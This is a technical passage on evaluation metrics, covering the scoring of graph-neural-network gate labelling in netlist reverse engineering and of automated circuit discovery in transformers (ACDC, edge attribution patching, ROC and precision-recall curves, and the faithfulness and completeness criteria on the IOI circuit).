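Macro-F1 and micro-F1 are two common ways to average F1 over the types. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the last column, 95.1%, so the 75 adder gates count as much as the 767 multiplier gates. Micro-F1 first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all types, then calculates F1 from the totals. A gate with a wrong label is a false positive for the type it received and a false negative for its correct type. The 22 wrong labels here therefore produce 22 of each, and micro-F1 is 1,089/(1,089 + 22) = 98.0%. Micro-F1 equals accuracy whenever each gate has exactly one label, so reporting both adds no information.

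A program that labelled all 75 adder gates as multipliers and made no other mistake would still have an accuracy of 93.2%, but its macro-F1 would fall to 73.8% and its adder recall to zero.

Alrahis and colleagues also tested a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that received the same numbers for each gate but could not combine them with those of neighbouring gates. On designs with one adder and one multiplier, it had an accuracy of 90.67% and a macro-F1 of 47.55%. About 9% of the test gates belonged to adders, so these two figures are possible only if the classifier missed every adder gate. On the dataset combining all 37 of their interconnected designs, its accuracy was 81.43% and its macro-F1 was 47.38%. GNN-RE reached 98.87% accuracy on that dataset, and its published F1 scores for the five types average 97.7%, so its high accuracy does not come from the multipliers alone.

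### What the 98.82% average includes

The average is the plain mean of the results on nine datasets, which are not independent because some overlap. Six contain different interconnected designs. A seventh pools the first three and an eighth pools all six, so some test gates count three times, although a new network is trained each time. The ninth contains isolated modules.

The average leaves out a tenth dataset, of counters, shift registers and small state machines, on which GNN-RE was 88% accurate. That test had only 72 gates. The program's only mistakes were labelling nine gates from counters as parts of shift registers.

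Of the nine datasets, GNN-RE had its lowest accuracy, 97.75%, on Add-Mul-All, which pools three others. It found 88.37% of the control gates there, compared with 98.23% of the multiplier gates. Of the gates it labelled as adder gates, 88.61% were labelled correctly.

Alrahis and colleagues also used this dataset to tune the network, including a setting they call depth, which is the number of wires across which each layer collects information. With a depth of 2, micro-F1 was 96.65% and macro-F1 was 91.84%. With a depth of 4, macro-F1 fell to 90.48% because the network did well on adders and multipliers but worse on control logic. They attribute this to over-smoothing. Control blocks in these designs are small, so many of the gates within four wires of a control gate belong to an adder or multiplier, and mixing in their numbers obscures what distinguishes the control gate.

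The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If the whole drop came from the control class, its F1 fell by about four points. The published precision and recall suggest that the test set had only 80 to 90 control gates, so a few gates would account for the drop. Small classes like this also make macro-F1 less stable than micro-F1. When Cai and colleagues trained GNN-RE on five different sets of generated designs, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for micro-F1 and 3.5 for macro-F1.

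Another tuning run, with more layers but a depth of 1, had a micro-F1 of 97.54% and a macro-F1 of 91.83%. It was almost a point better than the depth-2 run on one of these averages and no better on the other.

### False alarms in the search for state flip-flops

The imbalance between types is much greater when an analyst looks for a chip's control logic. Control logic is often a finite state machine, which moves from one state to the next depending on its inputs. A few flip-flops store the current state, and the analyst has to find them before reconstructing the machine. Papers on this problem call each of these flip-flops a state register, although each holds only one bit.

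*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares flip-flops by the logic that feeds them, which is usually similar for the bits of a data word but not for the bits of a state. The program clusters similar flip-flops and labels every cluster with fewer than four members as state. Over 19 designs, it averaged 100% recall, 30.49% precision and 88.37% accuracy. It found every state flip-flop, but on average more than two thirds of the flip-flops it labelled as state held ordinary data.

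The accuracies printed in the table are too low. On the smallest design, precision and recall are both 100%, so every label was correct, yet the printed accuracy is 71.43%, or 10/14. The design has only 10 flip-flops, but 4 of them store state, and counting those twice gives a total of 14. The same double counting reproduces nearly all the other accuracies. With the correct total, the average accuracy is about 92%.

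A program that labelled every flip-flop as data would average about 94% accuracy on the same designs. That is higher than the accuracy of a program that finds every state flip-flop, even though this one would find none.

The table below recalculates the scores for four of the designs. Its last column is the accuracy of a program that flags nothing.

| Design | Flip-flops | Storing state | Flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, none flagged |
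|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpio | 44 | 4 | 6 | 66.7% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| b14 | 215 | 1 | 26 | 3.8% | 88.4% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| cr_div | 4,171 | 3 | 11 | 27.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| escda | 113,432 | 10 | about 1,720 | 0.58% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Balanced accuracy is the score that Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021), in *ReIGNN*, chose because state flip-flops are so rare. It is the mean of two shares:

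balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of state flip-flops found + share of data flip-flops correctly labelled).

The first share is recall, also called sensitivity, and the second is specificity. Balanced accuracy solves the problem in the last column because a program that flags nothing scores 50% on every design. ReIGNN, a graph neural network followed by a check for feedback loops, averages 96.5% balanced accuracy.

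Balanced accuracy can still be high when there are many false alarms, as the last row of the table shows. An analyst would have to pick 10 state flip-flops out of about 1,720 candidates, but the score is 99.2% because balanced accuracy divides the number of false alarms by the number of data flip-flops, which is more than 113,000 in this design.

How much a missed state flip-flop counts relative to a false alarm depends on the design. One of the AES encryption cores that Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested has 15 state flip-flops and 2,979 data flip-flops. Missing one state flip-flop lowers the score by 3.3 points, as much as 199 false alarms do. They have a reason to weight omissions more heavily, since a missing state bit makes the reconstructed machine wrong, whereas extra bits make the reconstruction slower. But the figure of 199 comes from the ratio of data to state flip-flops in that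 core, and nobody chose it as a weight.

On a small serial interface with 69 flip-flops, ReIGNN found all 10 state flip-flops, but its balanced accuracy was only 74.57%. This corresponds to about 30 false alarms and a precision of 25%, much better than the 0.58% in the last row of the table. The false alarms came from counters. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a counter is a kind of state machine, but they label its flip-flops as data in their reference because those flip-flops do not hold the state of the control logic. An analyst who defined state flip-flops more broadly would count many of the false alarms as correct.

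Precision, or just the number of flagged flip-flops, shows how much work remains for the analyst. Pan and colleagues report precision, and earlier programs also look much worse by that measure. Their reimplementation of ReIGNN averages 95.2% recall but 19% precision on 18 of the designs.

### What a type label leaves out

Labels can be correct for every gate and still not separate the modules. One GNN-RE dataset has designs in which two adders feed a multiplier, and both adders have the same label. An analyst may be able to separate them if no wire runs directly between their gates. If one adder feeds the other, as in a + b + c, their gates form one connected region, and the labels don't mark where the first adder ends. Accuracy would be 100%, but the region's purity would be 0.5 if the adders were the same size.

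The labels also do not record which wire carries which bit, so an analyst who wants to use a solver to prove that a region adds two numbers has to work out the order of its inputs separately.

The correct label also depends on how the designer divided the source code. Of all GNN-RE's mistakes, 40% were multiplier gates that it labelled as adder gates. Alrahis and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a multiplier adds up partial products. Many of these gates may perform additions, in which case the adder label is wrong only because the designer put them in a multiplier module.

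Synthesis can remove the part of a circuit that a label refers to. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs*, give the example of a × (b + c), which a synthesis program may restructure into a × b + a × c. The output is the same, but no set of gates in the new version computes b + c. If the reference still assigned some of these gates to the original adder, a program could match its boundary exactly even though a solver would find that the gates inside do not add b and c. Zheng and colleagues instead look for a "fuzzy boundary", the smallest region that could be restructured to contain the original function. They score it with the Dice coefficient, which is equivalent to F1, and reach 91.3%.

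When an intact adder does exist, a small error can make its boundary unusable. In the Add-Mul-Sub results, GNN-RE labelled 81 gates as adder gates, of which 11 belonged to other modules, and it missed 5 real ones. If a missing gate belongs to the carry chain, the region no longer computes a sum, and an analyst would have to repair it before a solver could confirm anything. A missing gate on the edge of the module might be easy to restore, but it lowers accuracy by the same amount.

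Alrahis and colleagues also report 100% accuracy at identifying modules that have already been cut out of the netlist. They assign each module the type that most of its gates received, which was correct for every module they tested, including a 16-bit multiplier in which 11% of the gates had the wrong label. This result is not evidence that the program could find the modules' boundaries itself.

### Changing the structure and keeping the function

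GNN-RE's numbers describe the structure around a gate, such as how many NAND gates are nearby, not the function those gates compute together. Many different structures can compute the same function. Zhao and Shamsi tested how much this matters by altering netlists without changing their function.

They generated 2,590 random designs using multiplication, addition, comparison and bitwise AND, OR and XOR. They then replaced a random share of the gates with equivalent logic. For example, an AND gate became a NOR gate with inverters on its inputs. They then removed pairs of inverters that cancelled out and merged other inverters into neighbouring gates. Because they did the rewriting themselves, they could track every gate's label. They trained their own graph neural network, with inputs modelled on GNN-RE's, on only the original designs. In a second version, they added an estimate of how often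 each wire carries a 1 when the chip's inputs are random. This estimate depends on the circuit's function, not its structure.

| Gates rewritten | Increase in gates | Accuracy, GNN-RE's features | Accuracy, with signal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| 10% | 11% | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| 20% | 24% | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| 40% | 49% | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| 60% | 75% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
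| 80% | 100% | 44.2% | 51.1% |
| 90% | 113% | 42.5% | 48.9% |

Rewriting one gate in ten lowered accuracy by almost ten points, even though the circuits' functions and the correct labels stayed the same. Using signal probability almost eliminated this drop but lowered accuracy on the original designs by three points. It helped less as more gates were rewritten.

Zhao and Shamsi compare these figures with the 16.6% expected from random guessing. That baseline is probably too low, because a multiplier has many more gates than a bitwise operation on words of the same width, so always guessing the most common type would score higher. They do not report results for each type.

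Training on rewritten designs recovered much of the accuracy, so the netlists still contained the information needed for the labels, but the network had not previously learned to use it. Converting the netlists to a standard form before labeling might also undo many of the rewrites, but Zhao and Shamsi did not try this.

In *AppGNN*, Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) found an even steeper drop with approximate arithmetic, which saves area and power by allowing small errors in the result. GNN-RE correctly labelled 98% of the gates in exact adders, but only about 53% in 214 approximate adders designed by an evolutionary algorithm. On some of these, its accuracy was zero. Its accuracy fell less on approximate multipliers.

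This result is harder to interpret than the rewriting experiment because approximation changes the circuit's function as well as its structure. Some of the approximate adders in the study copy the lowest bits of one input to the output. Whether the remaining gates still form an adder depends on the designer's intention, which is not in the netlist. A program that compared functions exactly would correctly reject such a module.

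The loss was also largely due to the training data. When Bücher and colleagues added 28 simple approximate adders that set the lowest bits of the result to zero, accuracy on the evolved adders rose from 53.8% to 89.6%. Their own program, AppGNN, imitates approximation by deleting gates from exact adders before training, and reaches 81% without any real approximate designs. On evolved multipliers, however, AppGNN did 14.2 points worse than the unmodified GNN-RE.

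A high score on unaltered designs therefore mainly measures how well a program recognises the gate patterns that a given synthesis program and cell library produce for familiar kinds of modules. Alrahis and colleagues used the same synthesis program and library for their training and test designs, so the two sets largely shared those patterns. Their labelling program, GNN-RE, does generalise to some extent. Trained only on other kinds of adder, it correctly labelled 99.62% of the gates in a ripple-carry adder and 87.28% in a carry-skip adder. Cai and colleagues retrained GNN-RE on its original designs and obtained a micro-F1 of 97.10% and a macro-F1 of 90.15%. On equivalent designs with different adder and multiplier architectures, the scores were 92.78% and 89.63%.

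Reported accuracy is lower on other groups' netlists. *NetTAG* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14% higher accuracy than GNN-RE in labelling gates. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, GNN-RE must have scored below 88% on that paper's data.

In the hardest transfer test, Cai and colleagues trained GNN-RE on variants of modules from one system-on-chip and tested it on another. GNN-RE had to label each gate with the type of block it belonged to, such as the processor core, the memory interface or the serial port. With the best training set, it reached a micro-F1 of 84.46% but a macro-F1 of only 54.96%, so it labelled most gates correctly but did badly on some block types.

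The two averages also gave different rankings of the training data. Training on variants made by rule-based rewriting gave a micro-F1 of 63.28% and a macro-F1 of 43.57%, while training on randomly chosen variants written by language models gave 56.90% and 46.38%. The first set is better for labelling as many gates correctly as possible, and the second for recognising the smaller blocks.

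## Precision, recall and ROC curves over nodes and edges

Groupings and labels cover every gate of a chip, but a program that looks for a neural circuit picks a few nodes or edges out of a large network, so it can keep too many or too few. Precision and recall measure both errors for a single subgraph. But most of these programs have a setting that makes the subgraph larger or smaller, and a comparison at one setting may favour one program by accident. So researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the results across many settings.

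### From edge scores to a curve

Some programs give every edge an importance score and keep the top k. ACDC instead removes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence between the whole model's outputs and the current subgraph's outputs by less than a threshold τ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A higher τ leaves a smaller subgraph. Because ACDC does not restore the edges it has removed, it measures each edge's effect in the partly pruned network rather than in the whole model.

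For every value of k or τ, one compares the resulting subgraph with the reference and calculates two rates. The true-positive rate is another name for recall. The false-positive rate is the share of edges outside the reference that the program kept anyway:

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the AUC is the area under it.

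In the eight-element graph, the reference for the equality check contains five of the ten edges. Suppose a program ranks the edges in this order: 1→7, 3→7, 7→8, 5→6, 2→8, 1→5, 4→8, 3→5, 2→6, 4→6.

| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

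The curve has a height of 0.6 up to a false-positive rate of 0.2, then 0.8 up to 0.4, then 1. Its area is 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.60 = 0.88. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge, which is true for 22 of the 25 pairs. A random ranking has an average area of 0.5.

The AUC also depends on the number of settings tried and the way the points are connected. If the same program returned only its four-edge subgraph, straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1) would give an area of 0.70. A staircase that stays at the lower height until it reaches the next point would give 0.48. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the ACDC paper, uses this "pessimistic" staircase, as does *IBCircuit* (2026), which tests ten sizes from 10% to 100% of the nodes. With ten equal steps, a random ranking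 would get about 0.45 on the staircase, so an AUC slightly below 0.5 does not mean that a program did worse than chance.

ACDC runs separately at each threshold, and a larger subgraph need not contain a smaller one. The ACDC paper draws the curve only through points that no other run beats on both rates. An analyst with a new task has no reference and must pick a threshold without seeing the curve. The published AUC is therefore closer to what ACDC can achieve with well-chosen settings than to what a typical user would get.

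### Node scores and edge scores

The same formulas work for programs that select nodes, with reference nodes in place of reference edges. Calculating an edge score for such a program requires a rule for which edges to count. The ACDC paper counts every edge between two selected nodes, while Mueller and colleagues count every edge that leaves a selected node.

The choice of rule can change edge precision a lot. A program that kept elements 1 to 4, 7 and 8 of the eight-element graph would have perfect node precision and recall for the equality check. Under the first rule, its edge precision would also be 1, because only the five comparator edges connect these elements. Under the second rule, the four edges from the registers to the adder also count, so edge precision would fall to 5/9, or 0.56. Adding edges in a similar way can also change a circuit's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*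 reports that a set of edges selected by ACDC reached an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 when run alone, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when every outgoing edge of the components involved was kept.

Edge scores need a reference that lists edges, and a manual analysis may not include one. Wang and colleagues drew the IOI circuit as groups of heads with arrows between the groups. The ACDC paper turned each arrow into edges from every head in one group to every head in the other and added connections to the MLP blocks, which gave 1,041 edges. Geng and colleagues start from the same analysis and count 963. The two papers count 262 and 235 edges for the year task, known as Greater-Than, and 37 and 24 for the Docstring task. Their recall scores are therefore not directly comparable.

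Node references also differ. *CircuitKIT* compares six programs with the known IOI heads and reports recall and the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either set. Its best programs have a recall of 0.60 to 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.43 to 0.50. These figures are consistent with each program selecting 15 heads and getting 9 or 10 right, against a reference of only 15 heads, although Wang and colleagues named 26. One program selected 12 MLP blocks and three heads, and had a recall of zero. None of the three heads was in the reference, and the MLP blocks could not count as correct because the reference lists only heads.

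*S^3martCirc* (2026) reports each program's recall, the share of the IOI circuit's nodes it finds, when it selects 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. Because the number of selected nodes is fixed, a program cannot raise its recall by keeping every node. If two programs select the same number of nodes, the one with higher recall also has higher precision.

### ACDC's scores on five neural circuits

The ACDC paper tested its program on five tasks. IOI and Greater-Than use GPT-2 small. In Docstring, a four-layer model must name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The other two tasks use compiled transformers, one that calculates the proportion of x's so far in a list and one that reverses a list.

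Both baselines select nodes. Subnetwork probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and a penalty controls how many remain. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The researchers adapted both so that each method could replace a component's output with its value on another input.

ACDC's edge AUC depends strongly on the replacement values and on the quantity it is meant to preserve. Instead of KL divergence, ACDC can use a task-specific metric, such as the logit difference in IOI, which is how much higher the model scores the correct name than the wrong one. For the compiled transformers, the metric is the squared distance from the correct output.

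| Task | Other input, KL | Other input, task metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Proportion (compiled) | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reverse (compiled) | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

On the reverse task, ACDC's edge AUC is 0.200 in the experiment with values from another input and 1.000 in the experiment with zeros. The corresponding node AUCs are 0.312 and 1.000. The paper's main text states that ACDC beat both baselines on this task, but that is true only with zeros. With values from another input, the paper's table gives an AUC of 0.577 for head importance scoring. The reference has 15 edges, so the area under the staircase ROC curve would be exactly 0.200 if ACDC found three of them without a false positive and no other threshold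 did better.

One reason for the difference is that replacing an edge's value with its value from another input removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from the proportion model in which one edge carries only the positions of the list items. The positions are the same in both inputs, so replacing this edge's value changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero deletes the positions. The paper therefore uses a different reference for each kind of ablation. The ACDC paper tried to avoid the problem by randomising the position information in the replacement inputs, but the AUC for reversing a list was still only 0.200. Using zeros lowered every AUC on the three language tasks that used KL divergence, so zeros are not better in general.

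The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of the programs. On IOI with values from another input and KL divergence, ACDC had an edge AUC of 0.869, subnetwork probing 0.823 and head importance scoring 0.789. With logit difference, head importance scoring had 0.836, subnetwork probing 0.707 and ACDC 0.589. The reference includes "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Deleting them improves the logit difference, so ACDC never recovered them with that metric. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and several heads that the original analysis had not listed.

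In one Greater-Than run, which used the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years as the task metric, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were correct, but they made up only 26% of the 262 reference edges. The AUC for that setting is only 0.461. The run would suit an analyst who wants a short list of reliable edges, but an AUC mostly measures performance on much larger circuits.

### Edge attribution patching

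ACDC has to run the model once for every edge that it tests, and on GPT-2 small some of its larger runs took several hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges together. Let e be the value that an edge carries on the task input, e′ its value on another input, and L the task metric. The edge's score is

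|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|.

The gradient ∂L/∂e measures how L responds to a very small change in the edge's value. Multiplying it by the full change gives a linear estimate of how ablating the edge would affect L. Two forward runs provide the values for all edges, and one backward run provides the gradients. EAP then sorts the edges and keeps the top k.

KL divergence is unsuitable as L here because it is at its minimum of 0 when the model is unchanged. All gradients are zero there, so every edge would get a score of 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used the task metrics.

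Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third. EAP can have a high AUC even though its estimates are rough, because AUC depends only on whether reference edges mostly rank above the others. On Docstring, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by actually replacing the values, and they were typically about twice as large as those effects. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference had scores beyond ±0.25.

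Running ACDC on the subgraph that EAP returned further improved the result on Docstring. Syed and colleagues recommend this combination because EAP removes most edges with little compute and ACDC then tests the remaining ones directly.

### Recovery in models built with a known circuit

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit, a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The model has six layers with four heads each. They calculated edge AUC from subgraphs of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

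| Method | How it scores edges or nodes | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | averages gradients at several points between the two values | 0.81 |
| EAP, average values | one gradient, replacement by an average | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | learns which edges to keep | 0.74 |
| EAP, values from another input | one gradient, replacement by another input's value | 0.73 |
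| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | averages gradients at several points between the two inputs | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | averages gradients for individual neurons | 0.62 |
| Random scores | – | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | one gradient for each neuron | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | replaces each edge's value and measures the effect | 0.28 |

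The last row is the most surprising, because exact patching measures the effect that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may be a poor guide to what happens when many edges are removed together. On the ordinary GPT-2 small, exact patching best reproduced the model's behaviour on IOI.

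Small differences in this table mean little, because random scores should average 0.5 but reached only 0.44, and all the results come from one small model. The node methods are also at a disadvantage, because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges.

*InterpBench* (2024), the source of MIB's training method, has 86 small models with known circuits. On these, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, but the difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. The benchmark has fewer distinct circuits than models. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues selected models for *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), they excluded 48 whose circuits, in the form used for scoring, were identical to those of eight others.

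### A hundred reference edges among 32,000

Suppose a network has 32,000 edges and the reference contains 100 of them. A program with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a point close to the top left corner of the ROC plot, where a perfect program would be. It keeps 90 correct edges, but it also keeps 1% of the other 31,900, which is 319 incorrect edges. Its precision is therefore 90/(90 + 319) = 22%.

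In general, with P reference edges and N others,

precision = TPR × P / (TPR × P + FPR × N),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, the program could keep at most 90 wrong edges, which is a false-positive rate of 0.28%. All the results that an analyst would want to use are therefore in a very thin strip at the left edge of the plot.

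A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, shows this strip much better. For a random ranking, the area under the curve, usually called average precision, is close to the share of all edges that are in the reference, here 0.3%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends these curves for strongly imbalanced data, because readers of a ROC plot easily misjudge what a low false-positive rate means.

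Two programs with the same AUC can differ greatly in precision. For example, suppose program A finds correct and wrong edges in a constant ratio until it has 90 correct and 319 wrong ones. Program B finds 50 correct edges before any wrong ones, but has found 638 wrong edges by the time it reaches 90 correct ones. Both then find the last ten correct edges at a steady rate among all the remaining edges. With straight lines between these points on the ROC curve, both programs have an AUC of 0.945.

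| Edges kept | A: correct | A: precision | B: correct | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 22% | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% | 53 | 53% |
| 409 | 90 | 22% | 71 | 17% |
| 728 | 90 | 12% | 90 | 12% |

Average precision is about 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. B is the better choice for studying a few edges by hand. A may be better if the output is only used to narrow the search for a slower method such as ACDC, because the first 409 edges it keeps include 90 of the 100 reference edges.

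Precision-recall curves are harder to compare across tasks because a larger reference raises precision. With the same two rates, 90% and 1%, a program would have a precision of 75% on the IOI reference, which has 1,041 edges, compared with 22% in the example, although it separates reference edges from others equally well in both cases. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve is always the better choice for imbalanced data. They show that this area can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. If researchers pooled the edges of several tasks into one score, the same effect could favour programs that do well on tasks with large references.

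Tan and colleagues' results show this problem in practice. Their program trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of new models. On 16 test models, its median AUC was 0.946, almost the same as in the example above. The median reference contained 5.7% of the edges, so the imbalance was milder than in that example. Still, when the program could keep no more edges than the reference had, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462.

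They also trained a version in which edges could not exchange information with their neighbours. The median AUC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, but precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300, which an analyst would notice.

Tan and colleagues reran several older programs on the same models. In the table, AUC covers every available threshold, and average precision covers ten subgraph sizes. Precision and recall again cover only subgraphs no larger than the reference.

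| Method | Median AUC | Mean average precision | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |

EAP is far ahead of subnetwork probing on AUC but slightly behind on average precision. The ranking also depends on the number of thresholds. ACDC has the highest median AUC in this table, but when Tan and colleagues calculated AUC from only ten circuit sizes, as MIB does, EAP with integrated gradients came first and ACDC fell behind their own program.

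Precision and recall at the size of the reference are probably the easiest of these numbers to interpret. They describe one subgraph that somebody could inspect, and they don't depend on how the points on a curve are connected. But an analyst with a new model does not know the size of the circuit in advance, so results at several sizes help. When EAP with integrated gradients kept a tenth of all edges, its median recall was 1.0 and its median precision 0.289, so an analyst could expect that subgraph to contain the whole circuit, along with more than twice as many unrelated edges.

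### What overlap with the reference ignores

All these scores weight every edge equally, whatever its effect on the model. In IOI, Syed and colleagues found clear effects for edges from the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. But EAP's scores were centred on zero for edges from several earlier classes of heads, such as those that detect a repeated name. Finding 50 name mover edges would give the same recall as finding 50 of these earlier edges.

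A circuit with low recall can still perform the task. In one run on IOI, ACDC selected nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference, for a node recall of 35%. The ACDC paper reports that these nine heads are enough to complete the task.

A program may score lower if it finds only one of a model's two routes to the same answer. The ACDC paper illustrates this with a tiny transformer in which an MLP block computes the OR of two heads, both of which output 1. ACDC ablates the first head's edge, finds that the output stays at 1 and deletes the edge. The second edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing determines which edge survives. The reference contains both edges, so recall for this part of the circuit is 50%. Head importance scoring found neither, because a small change to either head has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. If an earlier analyst had listed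 only the first route in the reference, ACDC's choice of the second would count as one false positive and one false negative, even though either route produces the answer.

A single missing edge can disrupt much more of a circuit than the drop in recall indicates. If a program finds every comparator edge in the eight-element graph except 7→8, its recall is 80% and its precision is 100%. But the comparison of the low bits no longer reaches element 8, which produces the answer, so the edges 1→7 and 3→7 can't affect the answer. In a reference of 100 edges, missing such an edge would lower recall by only one percentage point.

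Mueller and colleagues note that keeping the top-scoring edges often leaves no complete path from input to output. Their alternative starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the part already built. Every kept edge then leads to the output, but some may not connect back to the input. For the nine-head IOI run, the ACDC paper deleted all edges that did not lie on a path from the input. When replacement values come from another input, this deletion does not change the subgraph's output, but it can change precision and recall.

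*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested whether subgraphs that overlap heavily with a hand-found circuit also preserve the model's task performance. For IOI, the smallest EAP subgraph containing at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it recovered none of that performance. The corresponding subgraph for Greater-Than reached 51%.

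## Faithfulness, completeness and tests of function

Faithfulness is one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for testing the behaviour of a neural circuit. They applied all three to the 26 heads of their IOI circuit.

### The three criteria

All three criteria use the average logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. Let F(M) be this average for the whole network M, and F(C) the average after ablating every head outside the neural circuit C. The symbol ∖ means "without".

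- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| to be small for every set K of components in C. After the researcher removes the same components from both, the network and the circuit should still behave alike.
- Minimality requires every component v in C to matter in at least one setting. There must be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large.

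For GPT-2 small, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap between network and circuit is 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit is usually described as 87% faithful. Part of that score depends on the MLP blocks as well as the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in these tests. When they ablated every MLP block except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

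### Two heads, either of which suffices

Suppose heads A and B both copy the correct name to the output, and the network answers correctly as long as one of them works. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Removed | Whole network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | – | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since it scores the same as the network. It is incomplete because removing A leaves the circuit empty, while the network still produces the answer through B. The circuit {A, B} matches the network in every row.

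{A, B} is also minimal, even though removing A alone has no effect. Removing A after removing B changes the answer, and the criterion requires only one case in which removing A does so. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither was necessary.

The backup heads give GPT-2 small redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

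### Why completeness can only be sampled

Each additional component doubles the number of sets K. The 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each subset needs one measurement on the network and one on the circuit. At one second per measurement, testing them all would take more than four years. The 68 edges that ACDC kept for the year task have about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

Small gaps on a sample of subsets cannot prove completeness, because a single untested subset with a large gap would disprove it. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each functional class of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Most of the greedy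 subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

Ten random subsets are weak evidence. If 5% of all subsets had large gaps, ten draws would have a 60% chance of missing them all. Uniform sampling also mostly tests large removals, because a random subset contains 13 heads on average and only 1.4% of subsets contain seven or fewer. The four greedy subsets that Wang and colleagues list have four to seven heads.

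For comparison, they built a naive circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap to the whole network is only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. The full circuit is more complete under typical removals. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, it stayed close to the network, while the naive circuit did much worse than the network. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the full circuit is apparently no better in the worst case.

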